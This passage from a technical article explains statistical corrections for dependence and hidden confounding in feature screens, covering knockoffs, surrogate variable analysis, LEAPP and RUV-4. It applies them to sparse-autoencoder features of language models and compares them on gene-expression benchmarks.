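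Du and Wu (2020), in *A factor-adjusted multiple testing of general alternatives*, report a similar pattern in simulations based on 1,634 Chinese stocks. The simulated hidden factors move many stocks at once but are independent of the explanatory variable, so the tests are dependent but not confounded. The share of false hits varied more with ordinary t-tests than with any other method compared.

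Some methods protect against dependence. Du and Wu mention Benjamini and Yekutieli's version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which holds under any form of dependence but has less power to find true effects. Like the original procedure, these methods require each p-value to be correct on its own, and confounding violates that condition.

The histogram of z-scores only roughly indicates which problem a study has. Efron shows that correlation between genes can by itself make the central peak wider or narrower, even if the theoretical null is true for every unrelated gene. A moderately wide peak could therefore come from either correlation or confounding. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Schwartzman that correlation alone cannot produce a very wide peak, so confounding is a likely explanation for one.

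### A method for dependent features

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, applies this kind of protection to sparse autoencoders. The paper is for social scientists who want to learn how two sets of texts differ without choosing the topics in advance. Carlson records whether each feature is active on any token of each text, then tests every feature for a difference between the sets.

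The method limits the chance of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. To find the cut-off, the researcher simulates what the scores would look like if no feature differed:

1. Subtract each feature's average from its values.
2. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for each text, and multiply all the feature values of that text by it.
3. Add up the results for each feature over all the texts, put the totals on a common scale, and note the k-th largest in absolute size.
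4. Repeat this thousands of times (10,000 in Carlson's application), and set the cut-off at the value that the k-th largest total exceeds in only 5% of the rounds.

The simulation multiplies the whole list for a text by one random number, so features that tend to fire together also rise and fall together in the simulation. The cut-off then reflects the correlations in the data, whatever their form. The guarantee holds for large samples and small values of k.

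Carlson applied the method to an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues. Participants saw one of two versions of a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. In one version the author had joined before reading an article on the subject, and in the other the author had joined after reading it. Participants then explained in their own words why they thought the author had joined. There were 1,033 answers and 12,005 usable features from an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

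With k = 1, which guards against even one false discovery, two features passed, with t-statistics of 5.0 and 4.8. With k = 5, eleven passed, the weakest at 3.9. Most of the eleven were about articles or about the link between police funding and crime. Raising k lowered the cut-off but did not change the order of the features.

The order was not in doubt in this experiment because Bursztyn and colleagues assigned the tweets at random. The participants' politics, education and writing style could differ between the groups only by chance, so α is zero by design for all such traits, and the marginal effect is the one the researcher wants. The tweet may also have changed what participants wrote about, which would move many features at once, but that change is an effect of the treatment, not a confounder.

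Nobody assigns refusals at random, so a screen for refusal has no such protection. Carlson's method would still limit the number of features wrongly declared to have a marginal effect. Feature C has a marginal effect of 0.60, so it would count as a correct discovery.

### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar proposes a different correction, called Model-X knockoffs, which takes account of the other features when it scores each one. The idea is to give every feature a synthetic rival and to see whether the real one predicts the label better:

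1. Create a copy of each feature without using the label. The copies have to resemble the originals so closely that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the statistical pattern of the whole table unchanged.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the features and the copies together.
3. Score each feature by the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight. Call this score M.
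4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with M ≤ −t) / (number of features with M ≥ t) is no more than the chosen false discovery rate. Select the features with M ≥ t.

The threshold works because a useless feature is interchangeable with its copy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. We can therefore estimate how many useless features lie far above zero by counting the features that lie equally far below it.

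Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled favourable or unfavourable. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them. By the formula in step 4, at most 11 features can have had scores at or below the negative of the threshold.

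Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest does not follow, because a feature can also miss the threshold when its effect is small or when another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar also suggests that the features with the most negative scores capture spurious relationships, but with this method some useless features should get negative scores by chance.

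In the knockoff framework of Candès and colleagues, a feature is null if it is independent of the label given all the other features. Enkhbayar describes null features more loosely, as those with no true association with the label. Neither definition mentions unrecorded properties of the text, which can be hidden confounders. If favourable sentences in the sample were more often about documentaries, a feature for documentaries would help to predict the label. It would then count as a true discovery under the knockoff definition, unless the other features already revealed which sentences were about documentaries. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected features are associated with the label and need not be causally important.

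Taking the other features into account can still improve the order. In the five-feature example, with normally distributed noise and unlimited data, the weights of a logistic classifier trained on all five features would be proportional to these numbers:

| Feature | Direct effect β | Marginal effect τ | Weight alongside the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
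| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| D | 0 | 0.225 | 0.14 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has moved ahead of D because C and D carry information about the template, which lets the classifier discount the template's effect on B. But C still ranks first, with a weight well above zero, and a knockoff test with enough data would select it.

The statistical guarantee also depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution with the same means and nearly the same correlations as the real features. Sparse features are never negative and are exactly zero on many inputs, whereas the copies are often negative and almost never exactly zero. Among the ten highest-scoring features, the least active fires on 5% of inputs and the most active on 74%. A feature that is zero on 95% of sentences is easy to tell from its copy, so the two are not interchangeable as step 1 requires. The 10% rate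 is therefore an approximation of unknown accuracy. The results also come from a single random seed, and another draw of the copies could select a somewhat different set of features.

A larger dictionary could make the weights more accurate. If the example had a hundred features like C instead of one, together they would identify almost exactly which prompts contain the template. Each would then add little information beyond the others, so each one's weight would fall to about 0.01, while B's would rise to 0.25, its direct effect. In practice, a classifier with limited data and a penalty on large weights may instead give a few of the hundred high scores. Surrogate-variable correction uses the same information more directly by estimating the hidden factor.

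## How does surrogate-variable correction work?

A hidden factor that moves thousands of features leaves a shared pattern in them. For example, features that respond to a template still rise and fall together across prompts after a researcher removes every feature's association with the behaviour label. Surrogate-variable methods estimate the hidden factor from this pattern and use the estimate to correct each feature's score. But the pattern alone does not determine how much of a feature's association with the label comes from the factor, so every method needs a further assumption.

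### The pattern in the residuals

The researcher starts by regressing each feature on the behaviour label and keeping the residuals, the part of the activations that the label doesn't explain. In the notation of the five-feature example, the regression removes Xᵢ(βⱼ + Γⱼα) and leaves approximately

WᵢΓⱼ + Eᵢⱼ.

W, the part of the hidden factor unrelated to the label, still varies among the refused prompts and among the answered ones. On any given prompt, all features share the same W, but each has its own noise E.

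W is hard to estimate from a single feature. If the feature's loading is 0.3 and its noise has variance 1, W accounts for only 8% of the variance of its residuals. With a thousand such features, however, the researcher can average the residuals on each prompt. The independent noise largely cancels, and the average has a correlation above 0.99 with W. More features therefore make the factor easier to estimate. *A General Framework for Multiple Testing Dependence* (2008), Leek and Storey's second paper on the subject, describes this as a reversal of the "curse of dimensionality", the usual rule that more variables make a statistical problem harder. It also proves that including the shared patterns in the regression makes the tests independent, however strong the dependence was before.

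The residual matrix usually contains several patterns, which researchers separate with a singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes the matrix as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much variation each explains. Each pattern has one value per prompt and one loading per feature. If researchers subtract each feature's mean first, these patterns are the principal components.

The patterns need not match factors that a person would name. If topic and length both affect many features, the two strongest patterns may each be a mixture of topic and length. Adjusting for two different mixtures has the same effect as adjusting for topic and length themselves. In his doctoral thesis, *Surrogate variable analysis*, Leek (2007) accordingly defines surrogate variables as those linear combinations of the true factors that can be estimated from the data.

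### Why ordinary principal components are not enough

The simplest correction computes the top principal components of the raw activations, rather than of the residuals, and adds them to the regression as covariates. Geneticists use the same approach in a method called EIGENSTRAT, which removes ten components by default. It suits their data because ancestry affects markers across the whole genome while a disease is related to few of them, so the top components mostly reflect ancestry.

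Gerard and Stephens (2017) point out in *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls* that, in gene-expression studies, the principal components typically also contain the signal of interest. As an extreme example, suppose a screen has no hidden factor and the behaviour directly affects 1,000 features with β = 0.3. The first principal component of the raw activations is then the behaviour label plus a little noise. Once the regression includes this component, it accounts for the variation the label would otherwise explain, and with enough prompts the estimated direct effects fall to about zero.

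Components of the residuals avoid this problem, but adjusting for them can't change the estimated effects. The regression on the label makes every pattern in the residuals uncorrelated with the label, and adding a covariate that is uncorrelated with the label doesn't change the label's coefficient. In the five-feature example, the estimated effects would still be 0.30, 0.10, 0.60, 0.225 and 0. The standard errors would fall to 0.05 because the covariate accounts for W, so the z-score of feature C, which responds only to the template, would rise from 9.4 to 12.

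The chapter *Surrogate Variable Analysis* in Storey's online course text describes the same dilemma. The residuals contain only the part of the factor that is unrelated to the label, and adjusting for an estimate from the raw data may remove some of the label's effect. Leek and Storey tried a version of each shortcut on simulated genes and found that adjusting sometimes produced more bias than not adjusting. A useful surrogate has to include the factor's correlation with the label without including the behaviour's direct effects.

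### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek and Storey try to achieve this by using the residuals to find the right features and the original activations to build the surrogate. Their 2007 method, surrogate variable analysis (SVA), has four steps:

1. Regress every feature on the label and apply an SVD to the residuals. Keep the patterns that explain more variation than chance would produce.
2. For each pattern, test every feature for association with it. Estimate how many features are truly associated, and select that number of features, starting with the smallest p-values.
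3. Return to the original activations of the selected features, which still include any association with the label. Compute their principal components and take the one most correlated with the pattern. This component is the surrogate variable.
4. Regress every feature on the label and all the surrogate variables together, with a separate coefficient for each feature and surrogate. The coefficient of the label is the corrected effect.

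Step 3 allows a surrogate to be correlated with the label. If the selected features have no direct effects, their original activations follow the whole factor, Z = αX + W, and so does the surrogate. But if many of them have direct effects that line up with the loadings, the surrogate will also absorb part of the behaviour.

As published, this version of SVA selects the features most strongly associated with the residual pattern. Wang and colleagues instead describe it as selecting those with the smallest marginal correlation with the label. Their objection, that a feature with a small marginal effect can still have a real direct effect, applies better to the later 2008 version.

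The 2008 version replaces the fixed selection with weights. In the outline by Sun and colleagues, it works like this:

1. Take the strongest patterns in the residuals as a first estimate of the hidden factors.
2. For each feature, estimate the probability that it responds to the hidden factors but has no direct effect.
3. Weight each feature by this probability and compute new patterns from the original activations.
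4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles. Then regress every feature on the label and the estimated factors.

In the five-feature example, C and D should get high weights because they respond only to the template. In the first round, however, the estimated factor is still uncorrelated with the label, so the estimated effects of C and D remain 0.60 and 0.225. Both features therefore appear to have direct effects and get low weights. B does have a direct effect, but it may get a higher weight because its apparent effect is only 0.10. The method can thus start badly when confounding is strong, and Wang and colleagues note that the repeated steps are not guaranteed to converge.

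The R package sva offers both versions. According to *An Efficient Approach to Screening Epigenome-Wide Data*, it also has a "supervised" version for studies where the researcher knows which measurements are controls. *Surrogate Variable Analysis* outlines a newer method that alternates between estimating the factors and the label's effects. Before each estimate of the factors, it subtracts a shrunken version of the label's effects. This leaves some of the association with the label in the data, where the factors can account for it.

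### Separating the label by rotation

SVA does not estimate the confounding strength α. LEAPP (latent effect adjustment after primary projection), a method by Sun and colleagues, is more direct. It rearranges the data so that the label affects only one row.

Suppose there are four prompts, of which the first two show the behaviour. We can replace a feature's activations y₁ to y₄ with four combinations:

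(y₁ + y₂ − y₃ − y₄)/2

(y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄)/2

(y₁ − y₂ − y₃ + y₄)/2

(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄)/2

The first combination compares the prompts that show the behaviour with those that don't. The effect of the label cancels in the other three. The last of these is proportional to the feature's overall average, and the researcher sets it aside because it also contains the feature's baseline. This change is a rotation, so it loses no information, and independent normal noise of equal variance stays independent.

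LEAPP does the same with n prompts. After division by √n, the first row of the rotated data contains, for each feature,

τ̂ⱼ = βⱼ + Γⱼ(α + w) + noise,

where w is the chance imbalance of the factor in this sample. The remaining rows contain only the hidden factor and noise. Factors that the researcher has recorded, such as prompt length, go into the same rotation. Each takes up a row of its own, which the researcher discards.

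Wang and colleagues describe the rest of the correction in two steps:

1. Estimate the loadings Γ and each feature's noise variance σ² from the rows without the label.
2. Use the loadings and the first row to estimate α. Then calculate β̂ⱼ = τ̂ⱼ − Γ̂ⱼα̂ for every feature.

For the first step, LEAPP alternates between an SVD and an update of the noise variances, and divides each feature by its noise level so that the noisiest features don't dominate. Wang and colleagues use maximum likelihood, and show that the rotated rows and the ordinary residuals give the same loadings. The rotation makes the errors much easier to analyse because the two steps then use independent information.

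### Why the data cannot determine the direct effects

The second step is easiest to see by plotting each feature's marginal effect (vertical axis) against its loading (horizontal axis). Because τ = β + Γα, a feature with no direct effect lies on a line through the origin with slope α. A feature with a direct effect lies above or below the line by β. In the example, C at (0.8, 0.60), D at (0.3, 0.225) and E at (0, 0) lie on the line with slope 0.75. A is 0.30 above it and B is 0.25 above it.

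But the researcher sees only the points. Any line through the origin fits them perfectly if the distances from it count as direct effects:

| Assumed α | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row reproduces the marginal effects exactly. If α is 0, the template is not a confounder and C does have the largest direct effect. More prompts would measure the points more accurately but would not help choose between the lines. Only the direct effects of A and E stay the same in every row, because A and E don't respond to the template.

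With p features and r hidden factors, there are p + r unknowns (p direct effects and r confounding strengths) but only p marginal effects from which to estimate them. The direct effects are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them.

*Adaptive Estimation in Multivariate Response Regression with Hidden Variables* (Bing, Ning and Xu, 2020) proves this and shows that, under conditions on the noise, the data can determine only the part of the direct effects that is orthogonal to the loadings. With one hidden factor, this part is what remains after fitting an ordinary least-squares line through the origin. In the example, that line has a slope of 0.685 and leaves 0.30, 0.24, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, whichever row of the table is true.

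These numbers are close to the true direct effects and rank the features correctly because the direct effects in the example hardly align with the loadings. They would be misleading if the behaviour mainly affected the same features as the template, in the same proportions. To recover β itself, a researcher has to know or assume that some direct effects are zero. Wang and colleagues prove that it is enough either to have a known set of negative controls or for most features to have direct effects of zero.

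### Negative controls

A negative control has no direct effect, so it lies on the line. With one hidden factor, a single control can determine the slope. Features C and D both give a slope of 0.75 (0.60/0.80 and 0.225/0.30). Feature E also has no direct effect, but it is useless as a control because it doesn't respond to the template. It therefore lies at the origin, where it fits any slope. With r factors, the researcher needs at least r controls whose loadings differ enough to tell the factors apart.

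In practice the marginal effects contain noise, so the researcher fits a line through all the controls. For one hidden factor, the estimate of Wang and colleagues is

α̂ = (sum of Γ̂ⱼτ̂ⱼ/σ̂ⱼ²) / (sum of Γ̂ⱼ²/σ̂ⱼ²),

where both sums run over the controls only. Controls with large loadings and little noise count the most.

This is nearly the same as RUV-4, one of a family of methods for "removing unwanted variation". Gagnon-Bartsch, Jacob and Speed introduced RUV-4 in a 2013 technical report. The method estimates the loadings from data without the label's effect, fits the controls by ordinary least squares, and subtracts the result from the other features. Wang and colleagues estimate the loadings differently and weight the controls by their noise.

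An earlier method, RUV-2, estimates the hidden factor from the controls alone and adds it to the regression as a covariate. RUV-4 estimates the loadings from all the features and uses the controls only to estimate α. Gerard and Stephens work out when the two methods are equivalent.

The R package that Gagnon-Bartsch documents in *Package {ruv}* (2019) requires the user to specify the controls. Gerard and Stephens describe two common sources of controls in genetics. Spike-in controls are known material that the laboratory adds to each sample. They reflect technical factors such as the batch, but not a patient's ancestry, because they don't come from the patient. Housekeeping genes, which keep a cell running, can reflect both technical and biological factors, but the researcher has to assume that the disease doesn't affect them.

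The slope will be wrong if a researcher picks the wrong control. For example, using B as the only control would give a slope of 0.10/−0.2 = −0.5. This case is the first row of the table above, in which C has a direct effect of 1.00.

### Direct effects that are mostly zero

Without known controls, the researcher can assume that most features have no direct effect. Most of the points then lie close to the line, and the features with direct effects are outliers. The researcher can then fit the line with one of the many statistical methods that keep outliers from pulling it away.

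Ordinary least squares is a poor choice because it squares the distances, which gives distant points a large influence. In the example it gave 0.685. Minimising the sum of the absolute distances gives exactly 0.75. Wang and colleagues choose the α that minimises

sum over all features of ρ((τ̂ⱼ − Γ̂ⱼα)/σ̂ⱼ),

where ρ is a function that limits the influence of large distances. In their simulations they use Tukey's bisquare, which behaves like a square near zero and then levels off, so that a feature far from the line has no influence on the slope.

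LEAPP reaches a similar result iteratively. It marks features far from the current line as having direct effects, subtracts those effects, refits the line, and repeats. It then ranks the features by their distance from the final line relative to their noise.

The number of direct effects the method can tolerate depends on the loadings. The proof by Wang and colleagues allows at most (p − s)/2 features to have a direct effect. With one hidden factor, s must be large enough that any set of s features includes at least one that responds to the factor. If every feature responds, s is 1 and nearly half of the features may have direct effects. If 6,000 features in a dictionary of 16,384 don't respond, s is 6,001 and the limit falls to 5,191. The limit falls because features that don't respond to the factor contain no information about α, so they can't help form the majority.

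By this count, the five-feature example allows only one direct effect, because A and E don't respond to the template, but it has two, on A and B. The condition guarantees success but isn't always necessary. Here the robust line still has the right slope because two of the three features that do respond, C and D, lie on the same line.

The methods so far differ in how they find the hidden factor and in how they keep the behaviour out of it:

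| Method | Estimate of the hidden factor or its loadings | How it keeps the behaviour out |
|---|---|---|
| Top principal components | Raw activations | It doesn't; works if the factor is much stronger than the behaviour |
| SVA, 2007 | Original activations of features that follow a residual pattern | Relies on the pattern in those features coming from the factor |
| SVA, 2008 | Original activations, with a weight for each feature | Favours features that seem to have no direct effect |
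| RUV-4 | Loadings from data without the label's effect | Known negative controls |
| LEAPP | Loadings from the rotated rows without the label | Treats features with direct effects as outliers |
| Wang and colleagues | Loadings from the same rows, by maximum likelihood | Either known controls or robust regression |

### The five features after correction

With C and D as controls, α is 0.75. Multiplying α by each loading gives the template's contribution, and subtracting that contribution from the marginal effect gives the direct effect.

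| Feature | Marginal effect τ | Template's contribution Γα | Corrected effect | z-score before | z-score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 9.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B now lead the list, and the two template features, C and D, have dropped to zero. The researcher assumed these zeros by using C and D as controls, but would have got the same result by finding α from other controls and treating C and D as unknown.

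The correction also has a cost, since A's z-score falls from 6.0 to 4.8 although its estimated effect hasn't changed. The arithmetic above uses the true loadings, whereas a researcher has to estimate them from the same 400 prompts. Each marginal effect contains noise with variance σ²/n. Each estimated loading has an error of the same size, which the correction multiplies by α. Together they give

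variance of β̂ⱼ = (1 + |α|²)σⱼ²/n,

where |α|² is the sum of the squared confounding strengths. With α = 0.75, σ = 1 and n = 400, the standard error is 0.0625 instead of 0.05. The researcher would need 625 prompts to bring A's z-score back to 6.0.

A researcher who had recorded the template would lose just as much precision by adjusting for it. When two variables in a regression are correlated, the data contain fewer comparisons in which one changes and the other doesn't. The correlation between template and label is 0.6 here, which makes the standard error 1.25 times as large as it would be with no correlation. A correlation of 0.9 would make it 2.3 times as large. Wang and colleagues prove that, with many prompts and features and strong hidden factors, their estimates are as accurate as those from a regression that includes the true factors.

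Features that respond strongly to the hidden factor can even become easier to measure. The ordinary screen treats W as noise, so its error variance is (1 + Γ²)/n in the example. The correction removes W, which replaces Γ² with α² in that formula. For a feature with a loading of 2, the standard error would fall from 0.11 to 0.0625.

The variance formula assumes that the researcher knows α almost exactly, which takes many controls. With few controls, the error in α̂ adds to the variance, most of all for features with large loadings. For example, with 30 controls that have loadings of 0.3 and noise variance 1, the standard error for a feature with a loading of 0.8 is about 11% larger than the formula gives. Wang and colleagues include this extra variance in their tests, whereas RUV-4 leaves it out.

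For robust regression, the formula requires the sum of the absolute sizes of the direct effects, multiplied by √n/p, to be close to zero. In a screen with n = 2,000 prompts and p = 16,384 features, 100 direct effects of size 0.3 give 0.08, but 1,000 of them give 0.82. With 1,000 effects, robust regression may still find roughly the right line, but the standard errors would be less reliable.

### A test for confounding

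The estimate of α also gives a test of whether the hidden factors are confounders at all. If the true α is zero, α̂ differs from zero only through chance imbalance, which has a typical size of 1/√n for each factor. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate

n · α̂ᵀα̂,

the number of prompts times the sum of the squared estimates. Without confounding, this follows a chi-square distribution with r degrees of freedom, one for each hidden factor. In the example, the statistic is 400 × 0.75² = 225, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one factor.

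With many prompts, the test detects confounding too weak to matter much. For one factor and 2,000 prompts, an α̂ of 0.044 is significant but would add only 0.035 to the marginal effect of a feature with a loading of 0.8. The size of α̂ is therefore more informative than its p-value. The test also depends on the same assumption as the correction. If the controls have direct effects, α̂ can differ from zero without any confounding. In addition, a factor missing from the estimated set can't contribute to the statistic.

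The correction can be useful even when the test finds nothing. The first row of the rotated data contains α + w, so the fitted line measures the imbalance in the sample, including the part due to chance, and subtracting it removes both. To show how large the chance part can be, Gerard and Stephens randomly assigned 20 samples from a gene-expression data set to two groups of ten, so that no gene had a true association with the group. In each of three random splits, the p-values still departed clearly from the even spread that theory predicts, because a hidden factor that happened to differ between the groups shifted many genes at once.

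### Choosing the number of factors

All these methods need to know r, the number of hidden factors. An SVD always finds a strongest pattern, even in pure noise, so the researcher has to decide which patterns are real. Leek and Storey use a permutation test based on a method by Buja and Eyuboglu:

1. Calculate the share of the residual variation that each pattern explains.
2. Shuffle the residuals of each feature across the prompts, with a different shuffle for every feature. This keeps each feature's values but destroys any pattern that the features share.
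3. Regress the shuffled values on the label again, and calculate the shares for the new residuals.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value of the k-th pattern is the proportion of shuffles in which the k-th share was at least as large as the real one.
5. Keep the patterns whose p-values fall below a chosen threshold, and stop at the first that fails.

This is the default in the sva package. According to Sun and colleagues, the 2008 version uses 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.1.

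No such test can detect very weak factors. When all features have noise of variance 1, a standard result is that the squared loadings must add up to about √(p/n) for a factor to be detectable, where p is the number of features and n is the number of prompts. For 2,000 prompts and 16,384 features, this limit is 2.9, equivalent to loadings of 0.3 on about 32 features. Sun and colleagues add that a factor can be strong enough to detect but too weak to estimate well, and that including such a factor makes the estimate of the hidden part worse.

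Another approach is bi-cross-validation, which hides random blocks of the data matrix and chooses the r that predicts them best. Wang and colleagues compared it with a method by Onatski, which looks for a break in the sizes of the patterns. For three gene data sets, with 143, 84 and 31 samples, bi-cross-validation chose 33, 25 and 11 factors, while Onatski's method chose 2, 9 and 3.

The number of factors chosen can change the result of the confounding test. In the 84-sample data set comparing men and women, the test gave a p-value of 0.74 with one factor, 0.03 with three and about one in a million with 25. A researcher who had stopped at one factor would have concluded there was no confounding.

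Using too many factors usually harms the ranking less than using too few. The extra patterns are weak, so they tend to change the corrected effects only slightly. In the same data set, the quality of the top 100 genes was nearly constant from three factors to 40. However, the z-scores became less trustworthy, as their standard deviation rose from 1.13 to 2.07 when it should have been close to 1. Wang and colleagues recommend dividing all the z-scores by a robust estimate of their spread. Like Efron's empirical null, this changes which features count as hits but not their order.

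## Did the correction repair rankings of genes?

We can only judge a corrected ranking if we know which genes belong at the top, and for most real data we don't. Statisticians have tested the corrections on simulated genes, whose effects they set themselves, and on a few real comparisons where some of the genes that belong at the top are known from biology. The corrections usually improved the rankings in simulations, but did so less consistently on real genes. Later work also found conditions under which a correction creates false hits.

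### The first tests of SVA

Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies, each with 1,000 genes measured in 20 samples from two disease classes. The disease affected genes 1 to 300 and a hidden factor affected genes 200 to 500. The factor was independent of the disease, as it would be in a randomised experiment. The 2007 version of SVA found exactly one surrogate variable in 99.5% of the studies, and the surrogate's correlation with the true factor averaged 0.95. The method picked out only 30.5% of the genes that the factor affected, along with 9.9% of those it didn't, but the surrogate was still accurate because it pools many genes.

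Leek and Storey then measured how much each gene's rank varied from one simulated study to the next. Ranks varied widely without a correction, but with SVA they were about as stable as in studies with no hidden factor. However, this result concerns chance imbalance, not confounding.

A second set of simulations did include confounding, with an average correlation of 0.50 between factor and disease. The surrogate's average correlation with the true factor hardly changed, at 0.94, but its standard deviation across studies rose from 0.05 to 0.22. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, an average that high with a spread that wide means the correlation must have been far lower in a few studies. For example, a correlation of 0.99 in 95% of the studies and 0 in the rest would give almost exactly these figures. Leek and Storey report correct p-values for the unaffected genes here too, but describe the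 gain in ranking only for the first set.

Leek and Storey also tested SVA on real data where they knew the hidden factor. Of 133 kidney samples, 74 came from the outer part of the kidney and 59 from the inner part, a difference that affects thousands of genes. They looked for genes that change with age and withheld the tissue type from SVA. The top surrogate had a correlation of 0.86 with tissue type. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the uncorrected analysis found 422 genes, SVA found 563, and an analysis with the recorded tissue type found 795. About 96% of SVA's hits were also hits in that last analysis, so the genes SVA added were mostly sound. But SVA recovered only 116 of the 373 genes added by including the recorded tissue type.

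The comparison of BRCA1 and BRCA2 breast cancers that Efron used gave a more doubtful result. SVA reduced the hits at a 5% false discovery rate from 96 to 52 and moved several highly ranked genes far down the list. One gene, *EIF2S2*, was a hit in the uncorrected analysis at a looser threshold, but its expression in four of the BRCA2 tumours was nearly the same as in the BRCA1 tumours. The apparent difference came from only some of the BRCA2 tumours, so the mutation probably didn't cause it. However, Sun and colleagues report that the 2008 version of SVA reduced the width of the central peak of the test statistics in these data only from 1.55 to 1.43, while LEAPP reduced it to 1.02. Theory predicts a width of 1, so some of the 52 remaining hits may still be false.

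### Comparison with an oracle

Sun and colleagues compared the rankings of LEAPP, SVA, EIGENSTRAT (which uses principal components of the raw data) and an uncorrected analysis with those of an "oracle", a regression that was given the hidden factor. Their simulated studies had 60 subjects, 1,000 genes and one hidden factor, and the treatment affected a tenth of the genes. They scored each ranking by its AUC, here the probability that a gene with a true effect outranks one without.

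When the factor was uncorrelated with the treatment, the three corrections did about equally well. When the two were correlated, the oracle always came first and LEAPP second. The order of SVA, EIGENSTRAT and the uncorrected ranking depended on the setting, and sometimes the uncorrected ranking was the best of the three.

The treatment ratio and the factor ratio set how strong the treatment and the hidden factor are relative to the noise. At a treatment ratio of 1, an affected gene has an expected z-score of about 3.2 without the hidden factor. At a factor ratio of 1, a hidden factor perfectly correlated with the treatment would shift a typical gene's z-score by about 1. With a treatment ratio of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the factor and the treatment, SVA ranked genes worse than no correction at a factor ratio of 2, but better at a factor ratio of 4.

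Sun and colleagues also added subjects until SVA matched the AUC that LEAPP reached with 60. They stopped at 120. These are the numbers SVA needed at a treatment ratio of 1:

| Factor ratio | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| 1 | 66 | 90 | 120 or more |
| 2 | 64 | 76 | 120 or more |
| 4 | 64 | 66 | 90 |
| 8 | 62 | 66 | 76 |

SVA falls furthest behind LEAPP when the factor is moderately strong and highly correlated with the treatment. Both methods find a strong factor easily, and neither can do much about a very weak one. In the top right cell, for example, the squared loadings for the part of the factor unrelated to the treatment add up to about 3.6. This is below the detection limit of about 4.1 for a study of this size, so LEAPP can barely detect the factor either.

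The comparison favours LEAPP in one respect, because Sun and colleagues generated the data from the model that LEAPP assumes. They therefore also tested the methods on data from the AGEMAP study, which measured 8,932 gene probes in 16 tissues of 40 mice, ten at each of four ages. Nobody knows which genes change with age, but some aspects of ageing occur in all tissues, so a good ranking method should place some of the same genes near the top in several tissues.

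LEAPP's lists overlapped most between tissues at almost every list length. EIGENSTRAT usually came second and SVA third, and the uncorrected lists overlapped least. A confounder shared by all tissues could also produce overlap, for instance if the laboratory had processed all the young mice in one batch, but then the uncorrected lists should have overlapped strongly. LEAPP still had the most overlap whether the researchers fixed the number of factors at one, two or three or estimated it from the data, while the other two corrections did worse with the estimated number.

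### The sex-chromosome benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested SVA under heavier confounding, in simulations where the hidden factors explained half the variance of the label (a correlation of about 0.7). There were 5,000 genes, 5% of them with a direct effect, and either 100 or 500 samples. SVA placed more true hits among the top 100 than an uncorrected analysis did, but far fewer than LEAPP, RUV-4 or Wang and colleagues' own methods. Both SVA and the uncorrected analysis also far exceeded the target of 20% false discoveries.

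The results on real data were different. Gagnon-Bartsch, Jacob and Speed had proposed using the subjects' sex as the label, because the genes that differ between men and women should mostly lie on the X and Y chromosomes or relate to them. About one human gene in twenty lies on these chromosomes, so a random list of 100 genes would include around five that do. The table shows how many of the top 100 genes lie on X or Y in two data sets. The scores for SVA, LEAPP and RUV-4 come from Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, and the other two rows come from Wang and colleagues.

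| Correction | 84 samples | 31 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 20 |
| SVA | 27 | 26 |
| LEAPP | 26 | 27 |
| RUV-4 | 28 | 31 |
| Maximum likelihood with robust regression | 27 | 31 |

All the corrections improved the list, and SVA did about as well as the rest. The benchmark may not distinguish good methods from adequate ones, since only some genes on the sex chromosomes differ enough between men and women to be found. Finding 27 sex-chromosome genes among 100 also doesn't mean the precision is 27%, because some of the other 73 genes may truly differ too.

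The gain in the first data set is solid, because any number of factors from three to 40 gave a score between 25 and 29. The gain in the second is less certain. Bi-cross-validation chose 11 factors, which gave a score of 31, but seven factors gave 23 and 15 factors gave 25. The differences between the methods in that column are no larger than the effect of choosing a different number of factors.

Correction helped less in a larger version of the benchmark. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation* (2017) introduces MOUTHWASH, which starts like LEAPP but then estimates the factor's contribution together with the overall distribution of direct effects. The paper compares it with other corrections on 23 human tissues from the GTEx project, again with sex as the label. Most methods, including the uncorrected analysis, placed similar numbers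 of sex-chromosome genes in the top 100. The notable exceptions were SVA, which did particularly badly on some tissues, and the versions of Wang and colleagues' method that rely on negative controls. The controls were housekeeping genes, and geneticists disagree about whether these are suitable. Researchers should therefore not expect a jump from 11 to 27 in every data set.

The methods' estimates of how many genes differ between the sexes varied far more than their rankings of the top genes. The median estimate of the share of genes unrelated to sex ranged from 28% for one version of SVA to nearly 100% for several other methods. A correction can therefore produce a sensible ranking but a badly wrong cutoff for true hits.

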